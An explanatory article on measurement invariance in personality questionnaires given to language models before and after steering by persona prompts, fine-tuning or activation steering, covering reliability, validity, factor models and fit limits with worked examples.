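# Measurement invariance in personality tests of steered language models

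## Steering a language model and scoring its personality

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and the same model can write in many characters. Steering is any intervention meant to change how a trained model behaves, including the character it presents. Researchers who steer a model's apparent personality often check the result by giving the model a personality questionnaire written for humans, once without steering and once with it. This practice borrows from psychometrics, the science of measuring traits and abilities with standardised tests. The comparison works only if the questionnaire measures the same thing both times.

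A team might steer a model towards extraversion, see its mean score on the extraversion items rise from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and report that the model has become more extraverted. These numbers are invented, but real results are similar. In *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a prompt asking for extraversion raised the extraversion score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, from 2.8 to 4.7.

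A score could rise by 0.8 for many reasons besides extraversion. The steered model might agree more with any statement, or it might interpret two or three of the items differently. The rise might also be due to chance, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. Or the model might recognise the test and give answers that make a respondent look good, a tendency known as social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) measured how much recognition can matter by giving GPT-4 a 100-item questionnaire in batches, with a fresh session for each batch. GPT-4's extraversion score was 3.00 with one question per batch and 3.74 with twenty. That gain of 0.74, without any steering, is nearly as large as the invented team's.

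Those experiments date from 2023. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They asked each model to answer honestly and then to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating items, all nine models' scores moved in the flattering direction on every trait, which for extraversion means upward. This shows that the models can shift their answers on request, but not that they do so unasked. Still, an intervention that made a model slightly more inclined to please could raise its extraversion score as a side effect.

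### From answers to a trait score

The questionnaires in these studies mostly measure the Big Five, a widely used description of human personality along five dimensions: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation), and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Each question is a Likert item, a statement with an ordered set of responses. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one from the Big Five Inventory, "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others", with options from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

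Agreeing with an item can indicate either more or less of the trait. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of such items, lists "Make friends easily" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" as forward-keyed for extraversion, which means that agreeing counts towards it. "Keep in the background" and "Don't talk a lot" are reverse-keyed, so agreeing counts against it. Under the IPIP scoring rule, a forward-keyed answer keeps its value from 1 to 5, and a reverse-keyed answer of *r* becomes 6 − *r*. A model that answers 4 and 5 to the two forward-keyed items and 2 and 3 to the two reverse-keyed ones gets scores of 4, 5, 4 and 3. The rule adds these scores up, and dividing the total by the number of items gives a mean on the original scale, here 4.0.

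On a ten-item scale, a rise in the mean score from 3.4 to 4.2 is a gain of eight points across the items. Eight items could each have moved up one step, which looks like a broad shift in the trait. Or two items could have jumped from 1 to 5 while the other eight did not change, which looks more like a new reading of two statements. The reported mean is the same in both cases. Tests of measurement invariance are meant to distinguish these cases by checking whether the same trait level gives the same distribution of answers in every condition compared. A single item affects the mean more on a shorter scale. The Mini-IPIP has four items per trait, according to OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description*, so one item jumping from 1 to 5 raises the mean by a whole point.

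Keying does protect against plain agreement, which is one form of response bias (a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says). Suppose steering raises every raw answer by *c*, on a scale with *p* forward-keyed and *q* reverse-keyed items. As long as no answer hits the end of the scale, the mean score changes by

$$c\,\frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

The IPIP 50-item questionnaire has five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items for extraversion, so the shift toward agreement doesn't change the score. For agreeableness, it has six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, so the score changes by a fifth of the shift. If all the items were forward-keyed, the score would change by the full shift. Whether agreement could explain the invented team's result therefore depends on which items the team used. Readers can't determine this from a paper that reports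 only the mean.

Balanced keying reduces social desirability bias much less, because the flattering answer to a reverse-keyed item such as "Keep in the background" is to disagree. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-coded every item, GPT-4's average shift between small and large batches fell from 0.81 to 0.38 points, leaving about half of the effect.

### Three ways to steer

A persona prompt is text that comes before a task and tells the model what kind of character to be. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used the simplest version, which is "You are" followed by a description and then the question. Okada and colleagues wrote more elaborate prompts for fifty synthetic personas. They gave each persona a target level on all five traits and expressed those levels as adjectives with qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". Other researchers leave the trait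 unnamed and show the model examples of how a character with that trait answers. Wen and colleagues found that some teams take those examples straight from personality questionnaires. Persona prompts and questionnaires often share vocabulary, and if the prompt calls the model talkative, the item "Don't talk a lot" tests little beyond whether the model has used the prompt.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The change persists without any prompt. Fine-tuning, too, can use material from the test itself. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on items from the Big Five Inventory, paired with answers high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism. A good score on the same inventory afterwards would be hard to distinguish from recall. Fine-tuning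 can also cause off-target change, which is change in traits the researchers did not mean to alter. Its apparent strength may depend on the test. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on extraversion with three instruments. Fine-tuning gave the strongest separation on the Machine Personality Inventory, a questionnaire, although the team elsewhere called it notably weak on extraversion.

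Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activations. The researcher picks a layer and adds a fixed direction to those numbers while the model generates its answer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where *h* is the activation, *v* the direction and α the strength.

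The steering direction is computed from contrasting examples. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, began with 1,000 short first-person statements for each trait, 500 expressing it and 500 expressing its opposite. A language model had written these, and the team had filtered out clumsy and near-duplicate ones. They presented each statement as the target model's reply to "Tell me about yourself", recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them within each group of 500. The steering direction is half the difference between the two averages, so a strength of 1 equals the distance from the midpoint between the groups to the centre of one of them. This makes strengths easier to compare across layers. Bas and Novak used prompts instead of statements, five meant to bring out a behaviour and five meant to bring out its opposite or a neutral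 manner, each with twenty questions. They followed earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions of this kind for character traits.

Steering strength needs to be chosen carefully. In Bas and Novak's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, expression of the target behaviour rose with α, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence dropped steadily. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's text) gave steered answers a mean coherence of 49.3 out of 100, against about 88 for prompted ones. These averages include all trials, so they probably overstate the loss of coherence at a well-chosen strength. *FATE-5* (2026), which uses its own trained method of Big Five control, similarly reports that stronger trait control can make dialogue less natural. Questionnaire scores may not reflect these problems at all, because a model that can no longer hold a conversation may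 still produce a valid-looking answer. Blas and colleagues let the model answer each questionnaire item with a single letter from A to E, and checked fluency on separate written answers.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists treat extraversion as a latent trait, a quantity they can't observe directly but infer from answers to test items that are supposed to reflect it. It is less clear what that quantity would be for a language model. Okada and colleagues interpret a score modestly, as a description of how the model tends to respond under standard prompts, without implying that the model has a human-like inner disposition.

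A score must first be reliable, which is to say consistent. The commonest statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items of a scale rise and fall together across respondents:

$$\alpha_C = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right).$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² the variance of item *i* after reverse-scoring, and σ_X² the variance of the total score. Alpha is zero when the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. As the items become more positively correlated, the variance of the total exceeds that sum and alpha rises toward 1. Ten items with equal variances and an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, close to the 0.82 that the IPIP lists for one of its ten-item extraversion scales.

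Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 as adequate. Salecha and colleagues found alphas above 0.8 for every trait, though scores in the same study moved with the size of the batch. These findings are compatible because alpha measures consistency, and a bias that pushes all the scored items the same way is consistent. Alpha also needs variation among respondents, and a single model is only one respondent, so researchers who study steering get the variation from repeated runs or from many personas. If they pool steered and unsteered runs, the intervention moves the items together and raises alpha, whatever the items measure.

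The harder requirement is validity, which means that the score reflects the trait and not something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out the logic that psychologists still use. They define reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways. This second kind of agreement is called convergent validity, while discriminant validity means that measures of different traits are distinct from each other. Both matter because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. For example, questionnaire scores partly reflect response habits, and a rater's general impression of a person affects every rating.

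A researcher can separate the effects of trait and method by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. The figures below are invented for an example in which a hundred personas each fill in a questionnaire and write free text for a model judge to score. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, text | Agreeableness, text |
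|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | (.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | .60 | (.82) | | |
| Extraversion, text | .45 | .22 | (.80) | |
| Agreeableness, text | .20 | .40 | .35 | (.78) |

The convergent correlations are .45 for extraversion and .40 for agreeableness. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero and to exceed the correlations that share neither trait nor method, which are .22 and .20. The correlations meet both conditions. But a measure should also correlate more strongly with another measure of its own trait than with a different trait measured the same way. The questionnaire fails this test because its extraversion and agreeableness scores correlate at .60. Something about answering questionnaires, perhaps a wish to look good, is influencing both scores. Campbell and Fiske also require the traits to relate to one another in the same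 pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check.

Failures of this kind were common in the human data they collected. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that the matrix's raw correlations absorb measurement error and that the original guidelines include no significance tests. They keep the logic but apply it to estimated correlations between latent variables.

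Liu and colleagues scored extraversion by two methods, though they did not build such a matrix, and the two methods gave different results for how well steering worked. On the questionnaire, the persona prompt raised Llama's score by 1.9 points and activation steering raised it by 0.1. When GPT-4o-mini judged open-ended text, the gains were 0.83 and 0.42. The prompt looks nineteen times as strong as activation steering on the questionnaire, but only about twice as strong on the open-ended text. The extraversion prompt also moved the other four questionnaire scores, by 0.35 points on average. Some of that may be legitimate, since the Big Five correlate in people too.

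### Answers, behaviour and disposition

Authors use a rise in score from 3.4 to 4.2 to support three different claims, often without saying which one they mean. The weakest claim is that the model's answers changed. Repeated runs and a few rewordings of the items are enough to establish this, and it may be all that matters to someone who wants a model to fill in surveys in character.

A stronger claim is that the model writes, advises or negotiates differently. Testing this claim requires tasks that do not reuse the questionnaire's wording. Xiong, in *Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas*, recommends combining validated survey measures with behavioural tasks and checks on the model's activations. Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on another. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, reviewed studies on whether personality scores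 predict what models do and found mixed results. Some studies found effects on essays and risk-taking, while others found little link to honesty or sycophancy.

The strongest claim a steering study can make is that it changed a lasting disposition. Zierahn and colleagues list six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait: it is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, it distinguishes individuals, it influences behaviour, and it usefully summarises that behaviour. They conclude that language models do not fully meet any of them. A steering study that makes this claim does not need to show all six, but it must show stability and consistency. The type of steering matters for both, because changes from fine-tuning stay in the weights, whereas activation steering stops when the researcher stops adding the direction, and a persona prompt can act only while it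 remains in the model's context.

How well a prompted style persists through a long conversation varies by model. Liu and colleagues prompted models to be dismissive, added between 8,000 and 24,000 tokens of earlier conversation, and had a judge score how well the style persisted. For Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the score fell from 1.61 with the shortest history to 1.00 with the longest, the same as its score with no prompt. Llama's score rose from 7.62 to 8.45.

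## Testing whether a questionnaire measures the same thing before and after

Psychologists dealt with ambiguous score differences long before language models were steered. When they compare men with women, one country with another, or patients before and after treatment, a difference in scores could come from the trait or from the way people use the questionnaire. To find out, they model how each answer depends on the trait, estimate that relationship in each condition, and check whether it is the same.

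### A definition and a model of the item

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the definition that later work builds on, and credited it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Let *X* stand for the answers, *W* for the latent trait and *V* for whatever separates the groups. The questionnaire is measurement invariant if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

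for all values of *x*, *w* and *v*, where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers, given whatever stands after the bar.

In a steering study, *V* indicates whether steering is on. Suppose some steered and some unsteered personas have the same level of extraversion. Under invariance, both groups choose "agree" equally often on the item "Make friends easily". Steering can still change the answers, but only by changing the trait.

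Nobody can observe trait levels, so nobody can check this definition directly. Researchers instead assume a simple model of each answer:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Here *x* is a respondent's answer to one item and η is the respondent's trait level. The intercept τ is the expected answer when the trait level is at its reference value of zero. The factor loading λ is how many points the expected answer rises when the trait level rises by one unit. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the answer and averages zero. If an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, a respondent one unit above the reference value has an expected answer of 3.8.

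A researcher can compare this model's predictions with data. If the trait has mean κ and variance ψ in some condition, item *i* should have a mean of

$$\mu_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\kappa,$$

and items *i* and *k* should have a covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, of λᵢλₖψ. The covariances therefore carry the information about the loadings, and the item means carry the information about the intercepts. Meredith stressed that researchers have to model both. Cronbach's alpha depends only on variances and covariances, so it can stay exactly the same while steering shifts an intercept.

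A trait has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to choose them, for instance by setting the trait's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in the unsteered condition. The model also assumes that answers are continuous, which five-point answers aren't. For items with few options, researchers often replace the intercept with thresholds, which doesn't change the logic of the tests. Thresholds are the points on an underlying scale at which a respondent moves from one option to the next.

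### Four levels of invariance

Confirmatory factor analysis fits a specified factor model and measures how closely the model's implied means and covariances match the observed ones. In the multi-group version, the researcher fits the model to both conditions at once, then forces more and more of its parameters to be equal across them. If forcing the loadings to be equal makes the fit clearly worse, the loadings probably differ between conditions. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels in this sequence.

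Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same trait in both conditions, though their loadings and intercepts can differ. The researcher checks that the factor model fits acceptably in each condition and that every item has a reasonable standardised loading, often at least 0.3 or 0.4. Configural invariance does not justify comparing scores between conditions, because it can hold even if steering changed every loading.

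Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit increase in the trait changes the expected answer to an item by the same amount in both conditions. A researcher can then compare how the trait relates to other variables, such as whether extraversion predicts the length of a model's replies as strongly with steering as without it. Comparing means is still unsafe, because some items may get higher answers in one condition even when the trait level is the same.

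Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Any difference in the item means must then come from the trait, so the researcher can compare trait means. A claim that steering raised extraversion by 0.8 points requires scalar invariance. Intercepts can differ for ordinary reasons. In Meredith's data from 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests, the sexes differed on a test of general information in a way that the shared ability factors did not explain. Meredith attributed this almost entirely to the men's higher level of education.

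Strict invariance adds the requirement that residual variances be equal. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this level because comparisons of trait means do not depend on it. A steering study may still need it if it reports a standardised effect size, the change in the score divided by the score's standard deviation. If steering makes the answers less noisy, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same change in the mean looks like a larger effect. Meredith considered strict invariance necessary for fair selection, because two equally qualified applicants can have different chances of acceptance if a test is noisier for one group.

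| Level | Equal in both conditions | Comparison it allows | Constraints added with four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the trait | None | – |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Relationships with other variables | 3 |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Trait means | 3 |
| Strict | Residual variances as well | Trait means and the spread of scores | 4 |

With four items, the metric level adds three constraints rather than four because the researcher also lets the trait's variance differ between conditions. The scalar level adds three because the researcher now lets the trait's mean differ too.

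Even strict invariance does not quite show that a questionnaire meets Meredith's definition. The definition covers the whole distribution of answers, while factor analysis uses only their means and covariances. Meredith thought strict invariance made equal means and variances at each trait level almost certain, but gave no proof.

### How much worse the fit may become

The basic measure of misfit is chi-square, which grows with the gap between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. For a correct model, it should be close to the degrees of freedom, which is the number of observed means and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. Researchers used to reject a level of invariance when adding its constraints raised chi-square by a statistically significant amount. But with a large sample, even trivial differences are significant. This is a particular problem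 for language models, because a researcher can easily collect ten thousand completed questionnaires.

Most researchers now look at two other indices, the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{G(\chi^2 - df)}{df \cdot N}}.$$

The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, *G* is the number of groups, and *N* is the total number of respondents. Negative differences count as zero. A well-fitting model has a CFI near 1 and an RMSEA near 0. Under the usual rule, a researcher accepts the next level of invariance if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

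Perazzo, Granville-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, applied these limits to a seven-item questionnaire that asks five-year-olds whether their teeth make it hard to eat, sleep, smile and so on. They compared 768 Brazilian children at school with 193 at a dental screening programme. Making the loadings equal did not worsen the fit, and CFI went from 0.998 to 0.999. When the team also made the thresholds equal, chi-square reached 134.9 on 47 degrees of freedom. CFI fell to 0.986 and RMSEA rose from 0.015 to 0.062, so both changes exceeded the limits. The team concluded that scores from the two settings were not comparable, and suggested that children judge their teeth differently when they come as patients. The two groups also lived in different cities, so the setting may not fully explain the result. But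 if a setting can make children's scores incomparable, a persona prompt might do the same to a model's scores.

The limit of 0.01 for CFI goes back to a 2002 paper by Cheung and Rensvold, and the limit for RMSEA comes from Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*. In two simulation studies, Chen generated artificial answers with known differences in loadings, intercepts or residual variances and recorded how far each index moved. The results of such simulations depend on the conditions the researcher chooses, and other teams have set different limits. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, recommended a limit of 0.002 for CFI. Lampraki, Jopp and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale*, used 0.02. A fall in CFI of 0.005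 would therefore exceed the first of these two limits but not the second.

Researchers also apply the limits flexibly. In *Personal Recovery in the General Population*, CFI fell by 0.011 at the scalar level, and the researchers still accepted scalar invariance because the other indices looked good. That may well have been sensible, but this flexibility also lets researchers accept the result they hoped for. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that published tests tended to reach higher levels of invariance when researchers reported indices of this kind. A steering team should therefore choose its limits before seeing the results. It should also report the loadings and intercepts, since nobody knows whether limits based on simulated questionnaire data suit a language model whose answers hardly vary.

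### Two ways to gain 0.8 points

In a hypothetical questionnaire, four forward-keyed items each have a loading of 1 and a mean of 3.0 before steering. In case A, steering raises the trait by 0.8 and does not change the intercepts. In case B, steering does not change the trait but raises the intercepts of two items by 1.6, perhaps because those items share words with the persona prompt.

| | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
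|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Item 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Item 3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Item 4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Scale mean | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The scale mean rises by 0.8 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The configural and metric tests can't either, because adding a constant to an item changes none of the covariances. Only the scalar test can, because with equal loadings and equal intercepts the model has to predict the same rise for all four items. In case A it predicts 0.8 and fits perfectly. In case B the best single prediction is also 0.8, which is 0.8 too low for the first two items and 0.8 too high for the others, so the fit gets worse.

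A related method makes the two explanations easy to compare. The multiple indicators, multiple causes (MIMIC) model puts the intervention into the equations as a variable *s*, which is 1 with steering and 0 without it:

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\eta + \beta_i s + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \eta = \gamma s + \zeta.$$

The coefficient γ is the effect of steering on the trait, βᵢ is its direct effect on item *i*, and ζ is the rest of the variation in the trait. Case A has γ = 0.8 and no direct effects. Case B has γ = 0 and direct effects of 1.6 on the first two items. Leitgöb and colleagues point out that this method works with smaller samples than multi-group analysis does. But in its standard form it assumes equal loadings in both conditions, so it can't replace the metric test.

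A second solution fits Case B equally well. In this solution, steering raised the trait by 1.6, and the intercepts of items 3 and 4 fell by 1.6, cancelling the rise in those two items. If three of the four items had moved together, most researchers would trust those three and treat the fourth as the exception, which assumes that most items work the same way in both conditions. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a method called alignment that makes this assumption explicit. When the items split two and two, as they do here, the researcher has to examine their content or collect other evidence.

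### Shifts that the tests cannot detect

The same reasoning leads to a more serious problem. Suppose steering leaves the trait alone and shifts every intercept in proportion to the item's loading, so that τᵢ becomes τᵢ + λᵢδ. The mean of each item is then

$$\mu_i = (\tau_i + \lambda_i\delta) + \lambda_i\kappa = \tau_i + \lambda_i(\kappa + \delta).$$

A rise of δ in the trait would produce exactly the right-hand side. With four loadings of 1, a rise of 0.8 in every intercept gives the same data as case A. The scalar model fits perfectly, and the researcher reports a trait change that did not happen. Larger samples and tighter limits don't help, because there is no misfit.

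Whether the scalar test can detect a response bias therefore depends on how the bias lines up with the keying. Suppose a questionnaire has two forward-keyed items with loadings of 1 and two reverse-keyed items with loadings of −1, before reverse-scoring. If steering makes a model agree more with everything, all four answers might shift by +0.8. The test can detect these shifts because they are not proportional to the loadings. If steering instead makes the model give more socially desirable answers, the forward-keyed answers might shift by +0.8 and the reverse-keyed answers by −0.8. Those shifts are proportional to the loadings, so the test cannot distinguish them from a change in extraversion. This second pattern is plausible, since the models that Okada and colleagues tested could raise their extraversion scores on request.

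Chen's simulations show a milder version of the problem. When the simulated differences all ran in the same direction, the change in the fit indices did not grow steadily as more items became biased, so a questionnaire with a few biased items could look worse than one with many.

Meredith suggested that biased items probably reflect latent variables unrelated to the test's purpose. For steered models, an obvious candidate is a tendency to choose answers that please. Some researchers model this tendency as a separate factor to distinguish it from the trait. Otherwise, evidence about the trait has to come from outside the questionnaire, for instance from tasks that offer no flattering option.

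### When respondents change their standards

In research on organisations, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change that can occur when people rate themselves before and after an intervention. Alpha change, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, is a change in the level of the trait on a scale whose meaning stays fixed. Beta change means that respondents have recalibrated the scale, so that they now give a 4 to a level they used to rate 3. Gamma change means that they have redefined what they are rating.

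Health researchers use the term response shift for a change in the meaning of a person's answers. In 2005, in work on how patients rate their health, Oort connected such changes to the parameters of the item model. In Oort's scheme, a change in the trait's mean is true change, while a change in an intercept or a residual variance is recalibration. A change in the size of a loading means that respondents now give that item more or less weight, and a change in which items load on the trait means that the concept has changed. This approach separates true change from response shift within the same data, so the analysis can continue after an invariance test fails. Leitgöb and colleagues include later work on the approach among the newest methods in the field.

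When people are treated for depression, their scores may fall because they are less depressed, or because, after months of therapy, they use "severe" more sparingly or have come to see tiredness and low mood as separate problems. *Factor structure of mood over time frames and circumstances of measurement* summarises work by Fried and colleagues, who examined four common depression scales in two large studies and found that none measured a single trait acceptably and none was acceptably invariant. They also reported in 2016 that the factor structure changed as depression levels fell, which looks more like gamma change than a simple improvement. Such failures are common, but another study in the same summary found that a questionnaire on positive and negative moods remained stable over two months.

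A persona prompt could cause either kind of shift in a language model. If the prompt describes a professional comedian, the model may answer "Don't talk a lot" relative to other comedians, so a talkative persona would choose a middling answer. This would be beta change, which would hide part of a real effect. If the comedian treats making friends as part of the job, "Make friends easily" may start to reflect ambition as well as sociability. This would be gamma change, which should appear in the loadings. The item model describes only patterns in the answers, so neither term implies that the language model has standards or concepts in the human sense.

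### Finding a sample of respondents

Like Cronbach's alpha, the invariance tests need many respondents who differ from one another. Researchers studying a language model can create that variation in four ways, but not all of these produce the right kind.

The easiest way to collect many sets of answers is to run the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in its output. These answers usually can't support a factor analysis. If each item goes to the model in a fresh session, the random choices for one item are independent of those for the next, so the items have no covariance beyond chance and the loadings come out near zero. If the model answers the whole questionnaire in one session, its earlier answers can influence later ones, and the items may correlate only because the model keeps its text consistent. More repeats also add little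 information. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Rewording the instructions is a good way to check that a result does not depend on one phrasing, but rewording an item creates a slightly different item with its own intercept and loading. If the researcher treats the reworded versions as different respondents, the variation in the data comes from differences between questions.

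A sample of different models contains real differences between respondents, but it is small. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models, which is a large panel for this kind of research. They note that the usual minimum for this type of clustered analysis is about 50 clusters, and that with 11 to 20 models a test with a nominal error rate of 5% will give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Repeated runs don't fix this. The standard formula for the loss of information from repeated answers, the design effect, is

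$$1 + \rho(n - 1),$$

where *n* is the number of answers per model and ρ the correlation between answers from the same model. With 20 models, 50 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 25.5. The thousand questionnaires carry about as much information as 39 independent ones.

For most steering studies, the best choice is probably a large set of background personas on one model. Personas such as a teacher, a retired sailor and a shy student produce varied answers, and the researcher can give each one the questionnaire with and without steering. The descriptions should not name levels of the trait, or the items may correlate because the model has learned which adjectives go together. Lampraki and colleagues followed a recommendation of at least 200 respondents for factor analysis and 300 for confirmatory factor analysis, so Okada and colleagues' fifty personas would be too few. Background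 personas suit activation steering well but are harder to use when the intervention is itself a persona prompt, because the shy student may contradict the instruction to be outgoing.

The choice of respondents also affects what the factor means. *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies*, which discusses people who answer the same questions many times, warns that factors describing changes within a person may differ in meaning from those describing differences between people. Similarly, items that rise and fall together across twenty models may not do so across personas on one model. A team that establishes invariance across personas has done so only for that model and that type of persona.

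### Paired answers and answers that never vary

When the same persona answers with and without steering, the data are paired. A persona who hates parties will probably give a lower answer to the party item both times than its general level of extraversion would predict. Ordinary multi-group analysis can misstate the uncertainty because it treats the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated respondents. A MIMIC model that pools the answers can also misstate it. A longitudinal factor model is better, with each persona's two sets of answers in one row of data. The researcher lets the trait before steering correlate with the trait after it, and lets each item's residual correlate with the same item's residual in the other condition. The researcher then tests for equal loadings, intercepts and residual variances in sequence, as before. Lampraki and colleagues examined invariance over time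 in 543 adults who answered the same questionnaire twice, two months apart.

Before-and-after comparisons are easier to control with language models than with people. A person who takes a test twice may remember the first attempt, and events between the tests may also affect their answers. A model in a fresh session has no memory of the earlier one, so the researcher can run the steered and unsteered conditions in either order and hold everything except the steering constant.

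The opposite problem is that a model may give the same answer every time. If all 300 personas choose 5 on an item after steering, the item has no variance, so it can't covary with other items and the software can't estimate its loading. Strong steering makes this likely. The extraversion prompt in Liu and colleagues' study raised Llama's mean score to 4.7 out of 5. If every answer was a whole number, at least 70% of the scored answers must have been 5s. Answers this close to the top of the scale have little room to rise, so the items' loadings may look smaller after steering even if the model interprets the items exactly as it did before.

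Low temperature can add to the problem. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and at zero the model nearly always picks its most probable answer. If steering raises the probability of option 5 from 49% to 51%, and option 4 has the remaining probability, the recorded answer at temperature zero rises by a full point. Didenko and colleagues report a similar warning from Miller. In Miller's example of a true-or-false question, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate and moved its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

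With an open-weight model, researchers can avoid much of this by recording the probability of each option and calculating the expected answer. A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1 then scores 4.9, so small differences between personas remain visible. Companies that offer models only through a hosted service rarely provide these probabilities. Researchers using such a service can steer less strongly, choose more varied personas, or drop the item from both conditions and report this. Raising the temperature is less useful because it mostly adds noise unrelated to the trait. If the answers still don't vary, researchers can't test invariance and should not count the scale as having passed, though they can still report that the answers changed.

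### Comparing a model with people and with itself

Most discussion of invariance in language models is about comparing models with humans, rather than one model before and after steering. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Meredith's definition to humans and models and argue that if a personality test is not invariant between them, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if models have it at all. Similar average scores don't establish invariance. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one Big Five questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a scale with balanced keying scores exactly 3, which is within that range.

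A questionnaire that fails this comparison may still work the same way with and without steering. Suppose "Make friends easily" has a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.3 in a particular model. The item is not invariant between people and the model, so human norms don't apply to the model's score. But if the loading is 0.3 both with and without steering, and the intercept also stays the same, the item can still measure a change in whatever the model's answers reflect. The team could report a change in that tendency without equating it with human extraversion. Conversely, an unsteered model might match people on every parameter but no longer match them once it is steered.

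Both comparisons need a factor model that fits. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) set out the levels of invariance but could not compare groups, because no human personality model fitted any language model's answers acceptably. With misfit that severe, there are no meaningful loadings to hold equal, with or without steering. A steering team could look for a different factor model that fits the language model's own answers, then test it across conditions.

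The 2023 paper proposed comparing families of models, or models with humans, as future work. Steering studies instead compare a model with its steered version, and there may be no published study yet that tests this comparison at all four levels of invariance. If so, the published scores from steering studies depend on an untested assumption of scalar invariance.

### How strict the standard should be

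Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) think that language models should not have to meet this standard. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, they use models to simulate human populations, and they call the use of factor loadings and invariance as signs of a model's ability "both trivial and irrelevant". They point out that human groups often fail the same tests. In one set of countries, CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90, and another personality questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultures. They argue that it would be strange to expect a simulation to resemble people more closely than people in different countries resemble one another. They also want a measure that shows gradual progress, whereas a simulation keeps failing invariance tests until it is almost perfect.

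This argument has some force for comparisons between models and people, but much less for steering, where the researcher compares one model with itself on the same items and with the same personas. Studying trends still requires comparable scores. Bai and colleagues instead check whether trait scores in a simulated population rise and fall with age as they do in human surveys. Comparing the average scores of simulated 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds assumes that the items work the same way at both ages. If a prompt that gives an age of 60 changes how the model interprets "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", the age trend in scores will change even if the trait stays the same.

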